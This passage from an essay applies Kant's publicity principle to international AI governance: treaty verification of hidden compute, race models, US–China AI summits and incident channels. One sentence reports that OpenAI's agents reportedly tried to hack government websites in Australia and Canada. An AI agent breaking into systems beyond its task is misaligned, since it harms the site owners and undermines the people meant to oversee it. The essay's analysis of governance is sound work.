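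If the search would find a cluster only 30 per cent of the time, it would miss 70 of the hundred. Finding nothing would then lower the chance of a hidden cluster only to 70 in 970, or about 7 per cent, so Belmark would learn little.

The result also depends on Belmark's initial suspicion. If Belmark had first put the chance that Arden was cheating at 50 per cent, finding nothing would lower it to about 17 per cent with the better search and about 41 per cent with the worse one. A weak inspection therefore gives the least reassurance to the governments that most need it. All these numbers are invented, and nobody has measured how often real methods would find a hidden AI cluster.

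A treaty can deter cheating even if detection isn't certain. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a post on the forum LessWrong, borrows a result from cryptography. Cheating isn't worthwhile when the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty exceeds the expected gain. With an 80 per cent chance of detection, the penalty has to be more than 1.25 times the gain, and with a 30 per cent chance, more than 3.3 times. Sanctions and the loss of the treaty's benefits seem sufficient when the gain is an ordinary advantage.

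Deterrence is much harder when cheating could give a state power over all the others, because that state could then refuse any penalty. Deterrence would depend on catching the cheat before its AI system was ready, so a search that takes three years to find hidden computing power may be of little use.

### Whether disclosure makes states safer

So far I have assumed that Belmark and Arden would both be better off if they knew more about each other, but there are good reasons to doubt it. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman ask why rivals rarely agree not to arm, although doing so could save them a lot of money. An agreement needs monitoring, because each side gains by cheating. But monitoring that shows enough to prove compliance may also show the other side where and how to attack. Coe and Vaynman conclude that states can control arms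 only when some level of monitoring would reveal cheating without exposing the inspected state too much, and that often no such level exists. Their cases are Iraq's weapons programmes after the Gulf War, the great powers' arms competition between the world wars, and the Cold War.

AI is a hard case for optimists about disclosure. Scher and colleagues would let large data centres stay where they are under monitoring, but want parties to move smaller clusters into a manageable number of declared sites, partly because the chips would then be easier to watch and, if necessary, disable. A state that complied would show its rivals where to strike, so one that feared sabotage or preventive attack might reasonably refuse. However, intelligence agencies probably already know where the largest data centres are, so declaring those reveals little. The trade-off between monitoring and security is worst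 for small and military clusters, which rivals can't find by themselves.

Inspectors can also steal information. In *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*, Shah and Feldman (2026) worry about data centers where several companies rent space, because an intruder could walk in and plant a device. An inspector would have similar opportunities.

A different worry is that teams in a race become more reckless when they know more. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Each team has a randomly drawn level of skill and chooses how many precautions to take, from 0 to 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus precautions builds the AI first. The chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's precautions. The teams may also dislike each other, and so value a rival's victory less than their own. In this model,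 danger rises as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities.

We can see why in the simplest case, with two teams that each think the other's victory is as bad as a disaster. If both teams know their own and each other's skill, the leader can take only as many precautions as its lead allows, because otherwise the follower could overtake it by taking none. When they are evenly matched, the leader takes almost none. If neither team knows even its own skill, each has to choose as if its skill were average, and neither takes as much risk. The average chance of disaster is as follows.

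| What each team knows | Skill ranges from 0 to 1 | Skill ranges from 0 to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own skill | 67% | 33% |
| Its own and its rival's skill | 67% | 42% |

Governments already know roughly how much computing power they have, so disclosure would move them from the middle row to the bottom one. In the narrower range this changes nothing on average, and in the wider range it raises the risk from 33 to 42 per cent. Disclosure can therefore do harm, but the model gives a weaker reason for secrecy than its conclusion suggests. The model also leaves out treaties, since the teams can't agree to limit anything or check whether the other has cheated. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman show that telling rivals who is ahead can be dangerous while they are still racing. Rivals that have accepted a limit, however, need the information to check whether it is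 being kept.

In the third preliminary article, Kant says that other states would see a large hoard of money as a threat of war and feel forced to attack first. He adds that the size of a hoard is hard to discover, which seems to mean that not knowing its size prevents some of these attacks. A stockpile of AI chips is a similar threat.

Patell and Guest make a modern version of the point. They argue that America can more easily reassure a rival that doubts whether America is on track to get a decisive advantage. Publishing an accurate count of its chips would remove that doubt if the count showed an enormous lead.

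The opposing argument is that rivals don't treat missing information as good news. Scher and colleagues expect that, if chips were declared voluntarily, China and the United States would each assume the other was hiding some. In the late 1950s, American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. Satellite photographs later showed that the Soviet Union had very few long-range missiles, but by then the United States was already expanding its own force. Soviet secrecy had hidden this weakness, and the Soviet Union ended up facing a stronger enemy.

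I think the worst-case argument is stronger where neither side has much to hide, because disclosure then shows each side that its rival has less computing power than it feared. The argument is weaker where one side really is about to pull ahead, since the truth may be worse than its rivals feared. The leader can then reassure them only by accepting limits along with the disclosure. If it published its total computing power and promised nothing else, it might make an attack more likely.

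### An open treaty with confidential files

A treaty could publish every obligation without helping an attacker or thief, but keep the details of inspection confidential because some of what inspectors learn could help one. The START I treaty of 1991, which limited American and Soviet nuclear weapons, made public how many warheads each side was allowed, while a classified agreement covered the coordinates and layouts of weapons sites.

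For AI, the maxim would be "We will all keep these published limits and let inspectors check, and we will not publish site plans or the contents of our models, because attackers and thieves could use them." The parties lose nothing by publishing this maxim, and impartial people would have no reason to resist it as long as the inspectors had to announce any serious violation. The open treaty therefore passes Kant's test. It is also consistent with his remark that a secret article in public law is a contradiction, because a list of coordinates imposes no obligations. But if the confidential part exempted a particular salt mine from inspection, it would change what Arden owed the others and would be a secret article.

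Engineers may be able to reduce how much inspectors need to see. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes putting devices on every cable that leaves a data centre to record hashes, which are short codes computed from the data that passes through. An auditor could later ask for the data behind a particular hash, and the operator would have to send it to a secure facility that checks it without revealing the contents. This would ease Coe and Vaynman's trade-off at declared sites, but it can't help anyone find undeclared ones.

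Military and intelligence sites are the weak point in verification. The draft by Scher and colleagues allows fewer foreign inspectors and more automatic monitoring at sensitive sites. A state can publicly defend a rule like this, but these sites are also the obvious place for Arden to put a hidden reserve. Publishing the number of sensitive sites, and having inspectors confirm the total number of chips across them, would make hiding a reserve harder without revealing the sites' locations to potential attackers.

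The remaining problem is who can see the files. Under the draft, the treaty's technical body would give the United States and China everything it learned. Other countries would see sensitive information only if the council chose to share it. Tarn might object that the two states most able to dominate it would have a map of everyone's chips, and that each could veto an inspection of itself. The drafters have already published this arrangement and Tarn couldn't stop it, so it passes Kant's test just as a powerful ruler's open threat does, but passing doesn't make it fair to Tarn.

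A fairer treaty would let the inspectorate tell every member whether each state was complying, and would not let any state block an inspection of its own territory. Washington and Beijing would probably refuse to depend on an inspectorate that neither controlled, so the draft gives each of them its own verification effort. Both might accept inspectors from smaller states on their teams, and someone from Tarn would then have been inside the mine.

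## AI dominance pursued openly, and policies that need publicity

Suppose no inspectors came, and Arden finished its system for disabling its neighbours' weapons. The president could then stop hiding the system's purpose and announce on television that Tarn's parliament must clear its laws with her. Tarn would protest but comply. If she had announced this two years earlier, Tarn would have withheld the cooling equipment and Belmark would have bombed the mine.

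Kant recognized that a decidedly superior power has no need to hide its plans. His negative test depends on resistance, and people can resist effectively only while they have the means. So Arden's plan fails the test in one year and passes it two years later, although it is equally unjust in both.

We could avoid this result by asking whether the president could have published her plan before she had the power to ignore objections. Kant does something similar with rebellion when he asks what the people could have announced before they founded the state. But some states have been stronger than their neighbours for centuries, and for them we would have to imagine a time when all states were equally strong. We would then be relying on the judgement of an ideal public, and the resistance of real neighbours would no longer matter.

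### Leading and dominating

The American government openly says that it wants to be ahead in AI. On 4 October 2026 President Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, using his administration's preferred name for AI. *Trump Announces Formation of Super Intelligence Force* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes his post, which tasks the force's senior officials with ensuring that "America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence". Four days earlier Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, had announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones, according to Frudd's *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (2026). Frudd also quotes two remarks from November. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said of the race with China, "We must stay ahead", and Trump said that "whoever wins SI wins".

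China declared its ambition earlier, in 2017, when its State Council published a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its diplomats now talk more about cooperation. In Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), a foreign ministry spokesperson calls China and the United States "two leading AI powers" that should work together to improve AI governance.

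A wish to lead is different from a wish to dominate. A runner can tell the others that she wants to win without wronging them, and they will only run harder. Belmark could likewise announce that it wants the best AI in the world, and Tarn would have no grounds for complaint unless Belmark added that Tarn would have to obey it after it won.

The difference is less clear for AI because many people think a small lead would grow until nobody could catch up. If they are right, the winner could dictate to everyone else whether or not it had planned to. Trump's remark fits this theory, but it could also be ordinary business talk, and he didn't say what the losers would lose.

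Bessent wants the United States to stay ahead for defensive reasons. He says attackers are using dangerous Chinese models, and the best protection is for American laboratories to remain at the frontier. A government that cared only about protection should be interested in limits that would make both countries safe. Trump sounded less interested after he met the Chinese leader Xi Jinping in Washington in September. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes him as saying that the United States is "not going to be putting on brakes", and that "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." He wants to keep a lead, though he doesn't say that he wants to rule anybody. But a state that wants the lead for its own sake has no reason to stop competing once it is safe.

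A state's actions toward its competitors are better evidence than its statements about winning. If the United States refuses to sell China its best chips, it takes nothing that belongs to China. Its newer rules are harder to judge because they also limit what the owners of overseas data centres can do with their machines. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, the Commerce Department acted on 16 November to restrict Chinese access to advanced chips in these data centres, where Chinese customers can rent computing power. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

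Other states have mostly not united against American leadership the way small states do in Kant's example of annexation. Just before the Shenzhen summit in November, nine countries, including Britain, Japan, India and Singapore, joined the United States in a declaration on protecting AI supply chains. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that the signatories promise to act together against economic coercion and the smuggling of AI technology. China replied that it opposes closed and exclusive groups.

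The declaration is some evidence that its signatories don't expect the United States to rule them, but not strong evidence, since a country that depends on American chips might sign even if it was worried. Other governments already know that the United States wants to lead and haven't stopped it, so its ambition passes Kant's test, as China's does. We can infer very little from this about how either country would behave after winning.

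### Whether the test is unfair to weak states

Kant's test seems stricter for weak states, because a state can pass it by being strong. In Kant's examples, the rebels fail and the sovereign passes. The small powers that plan to attack a growing neighbour also fail, and Kant does not test the neighbour's own plans. Suppose Tarn secretly builds a modest AI system to protect itself from Belmark. Tarn has to hide the system because Belmark would destroy it, but Belmark can announce that it will bomb any AI system Tarn builds.

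Under Luban's repair, Tarn's need for secrecy is no sign that it is doing wrong, because Belmark would be wrecking the system for a bad reason. Kant's test also doesn't always favour the strong, since the large state that wants to annex its small neighbour fails it. However, Belmark's open threat still passes, so the repair keeps the test from wrongly condemning an innocent weak state but not from missing a guilty strong one.

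This suggests that a weak state's pass should count for more than a strong state's. If Tarn told everybody its plan and still carried it out, neighbours who could easily have stopped it chose not to. They may not have cared, but their tolerance is better evidence than their failure to stop Belmark would be.

Kant instead replies that, although a state with superior power can pass the publicity test, the maxims of states agree with right only in a federation for peace. He considers this federation the only lawful condition compatible with the freedom of states.

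A superior power's plan should then be judged by whether it is compatible with a federation of free states. An open plan to dictate to everyone is incompatible because it would leave no free states to join, but a plan to lead may be compatible. In the second definitive article, Kant hopes that a powerful and enlightened people will form a republic that becomes the centre of a federation for other states. He does not object to one state being stronger or more admired than the rest if it accepts the same law.

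By this standard, a state's attitude to common rules matters more than its wish to win. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes Trump as opposing "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. But he also said after the Shenzhen summit that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", so he doesn't reject every rule. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry says the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI.

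Kant would have preferred the Chinese statement, but we shouldn't make too much of it. Rules that slow everybody down suit the country in second place, and Trump accused the Chinese of wanting to stop American progress because America is ahead. We don't know whether China would still want the UN in charge if it had the lead.

Kant's reply explains why an openly announced plan to dominate is unjust, but it gives weak states little protection. The federation he proposes is voluntary, and a state with a decisive advantage has the least reason to join. Tarn could correctly object that Belmark was breaking its duty, but Belmark could ignore the objection.

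### The affirmative principle

Kant's negative test rules out maxims that would fail if people knew about them. Near the end of Appendix II, he adds the affirmative principle that all maxims which need publicity to reach their end "agree with politics and right combined".

A rule that everyone should drive on the left needs publicity, since it would be useless if the government kept it secret. Many other policies can withstand publicity without needing it. For example, a town council could announce that it is repairing a bridge at night, but the bridge would be just as safe if it didn't. The repair passes the negative test, but the affirmative principle does not apply to it.

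Kant argues for the principle in two sentences. The first is meant to show that a maxim that can succeed only through publicity agrees with politics. Such a maxim, he says, must fit the public's universal end, happiness, and the proper task of politics is to make the public satisfied with its condition. The second is meant to show that the maxim also agrees with right. If the end can be reached only through publicity, "i.e., by removing all distrust" of the maxims, he argues, the maxims must also agree with the public's rights, because only then can everyone's ends be united.

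The argument about happiness is weak, because a policy can need publicity and still make people unhappy. A despot who demands a third of every harvest makes the farmers miserable, but he has to tell them because they can't obey an order they haven't heard.

The argument about distrust is better. Kant treats needing publicity and needing trust as the same thing, but the despot needs the farmers to know what he wants and doesn't need their trust, because he has soldiers. We can repair the principle by limiting it to maxims that need publicity because they need the trust of the people they affect. People who know exactly what a government is doing and why, and are free to refuse, will seldom cooperate with a plan that violates their rights. They might if they misunderstood their rights or had been taught to expect very little, so even the repaired principle is a good guide but lacks the certainty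 Kant wanted.

Scholars have done little to develop the affirmative principle. *Kant and the Two Principles of Publicity* mentions two books on Kant's political philosophy in which the notion of publicity never appears. K. R. Davis thought the affirmative principle unfortunate, because on the most generous reading Kant had "duplicated his initial, and clearer, statement". The article blames this judgement on a confused rendering of the principle. That criticism seems right, since the two principles treat the bridge repair differently.

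### The US–China channel for AI incidents

The US and Chinese governments agreed at the September summit to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints their two announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House writes "SI" where Beijing writes "AI".

Washington and Beijing might want a channel for warning each other about accidents. If an American company were testing AI agents and they broke into the network of a Chinese ministry, Chinese officials would see an attack coming from American computers and couldn't tell whether Washington had ordered it. A prompt warning might prevent retaliation. Such an accident is not far-fetched, since Sputnik mentions reports that OpenAI's agents tried to hack government websites in Australia and Canada.

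The maxim behind the channel could be "We will tell the other government about serious AI incidents, so that neither of us mistakes an accident for an attack." The policy works only if the other government knows about it. If Chinese officials had never heard of the arrangement, a message from Washington denying responsibility would look like the routine denial of Kant's worldly statesman.

The channel is a weaker example of the affirmative principle than it looks, because it needs only the two governments to know about it and doesn't need the public's trust. Bessent's stated aim was more transparency between "the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers", according to Sedensky (2026), in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*. The two governments could have set up the channel without telling anybody else. It might even work better that way, since officials would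 find it easier to admit embarrassing failures.

AI incidents also affect people outside the channel. Americans might be in danger from an accident that their government had reported only to Beijing. Australians might have their websites attacked and learn less about it than Chinese officials. The agreed wording does not commit either government to telling anyone else.

That doesn't make the channel unjust, since both governments have announced it and hardly anyone would have good grounds to want it closed. But the affirmative principle supports it only with respect to the two governments. They could widen that support by adopting a fuller rule, such as "We will warn the other government at once, and tell the public what happened when the danger has passed." The public could then check whether the channel was working for them.

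The governments also have to find out about incidents before they can report them. *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, a commentary in the Slovenian newspaper *Delo*, points out that no American federal law requires AI companies to tell the government about safety incidents. The companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September promised to identify and fix safety problems, but the accord sets no deadlines for reporting them and doesn't require companies to notify regulators. The Super Intelligence Force is working on ways for the government to receive such reports, but it is not a regulator.

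China has more power over its companies, but the commentary describes supervision there as scattered among several agencies. Many of the best technical experts work at private institutes that can't demand access to a company's models. An incident channel between two governments will not prevent many misunderstandings if the governments don't hear about incidents.

### What came out of Shenzhen

Bessent had high hopes for the next summit, held in Shenzhen on 19 November. In a speech nine days earlier, he said the new dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. In September, Berkowitz (2026) had noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid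 AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would disclose. Three days before the summit, VOA reported that the channel was still not operating and the two governments were relying mostly on direct contact between senior officials.

The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported that the summit produced no major breakthrough, though the Chinese account included a promise of greater cooperation on AI. Bessent described the most specific result the next day, telling CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI. He said neither side should launch a major military operation without human involvement.

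This understanding needs publicity more than the incident channel does. A state can keep people in charge of its weapons for its own reasons without telling anyone. But if it also wants to reassure other countries that a machine won't start a war with them, they have to know about the policy and believe it. That includes every country within range, so a private understanding between Washington and Beijing would not be enough.

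Unfortunately, the two governments have given other countries little basis for believing in the agreement. VOA reported that it didn't appear in any written statement after the talks. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports Xi as saying that AI should always remain under human control, which is broader than Bessent's version and doesn't mention weapons. The Czech news site iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil* reports that Trump favoured at least minimal safety measures but hadn't discussed definitions with Xi. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

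The leaders could have published a text on AI, as they did on nuclear war at the same summit. Trump, Xi and the Russian president Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", according to News' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026). That declaration doesn't commit them to much either, but other countries can read it and quote it back to them, whereas for the understanding on AI they have only one cabinet member's television interview. If a commander later let a machine choose and attack a target, his government could say that the operation wasn't "major", and nobody could point to a text that showed otherwise.

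### Threats also need publicity

Threats are the most serious counterexample to the affirmative principle. A kidnapper's ransom demand works only if the family receives it, and Mutual Assured AI Malfunction works only if a state building superintelligence knows that its rivals will sabotage the project. If every maxim that needs to be known to succeed were right, kidnapping for ransom and other kinds of blackmail would be right.

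Kant could reply that a threat works through fear and doesn't remove distrust. This is mostly correct, but threats depend on a limited kind of trust. A kidnapped child's family will pay only if they believe that the kidnapper will then release the child, and a state will stop its project only if it believes that its rivals will then leave it alone.

However, Kant speaks of removing *all* distrust. The family believe one thing the kidnapper says because they have no choice, and they would call the police if they thought it was safe. They don't trust his maxim, and he doesn't need them to. To exclude the kidnapper, as we should, we have to read Kant's argument into his formula, because the formula's wording alone doesn't exclude him.

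The repaired principle also doesn't certify an ordinary threat to sabotage a rival's AI project as right, because the saboteur needs the rival's fear, not its trust. That doesn't show the threat is wrong, because the affirmative principle identifies some maxims as right and gives no result for the rest. Some good laws also depend on fear, since a would-be burglar may obey the law only to avoid prison.

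Some threats come closer to meeting Kant's condition. Suppose Arden and Belmark agree on a limit for AI training, let inspectors check both countries, and announce that they will shut down any project that exceeds the limit, including their own. Neither would sign unless it trusted the other to apply the rule equally, and publishing the rule and the inspectors' findings would help create that trust. The threat would then be part of a policy that needs publicity to create trust, which is the reason Kant gave.

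Tarn might still have a complaint if Arden and Belmark also shut down projects in countries that hadn't signed. They would need Tarn to know the rule but wouldn't need its trust, so the affirmative principle would not support using force there. It would support force only if they also needed Tarn's agreement, for instance because they couldn't trace the chips without its help.
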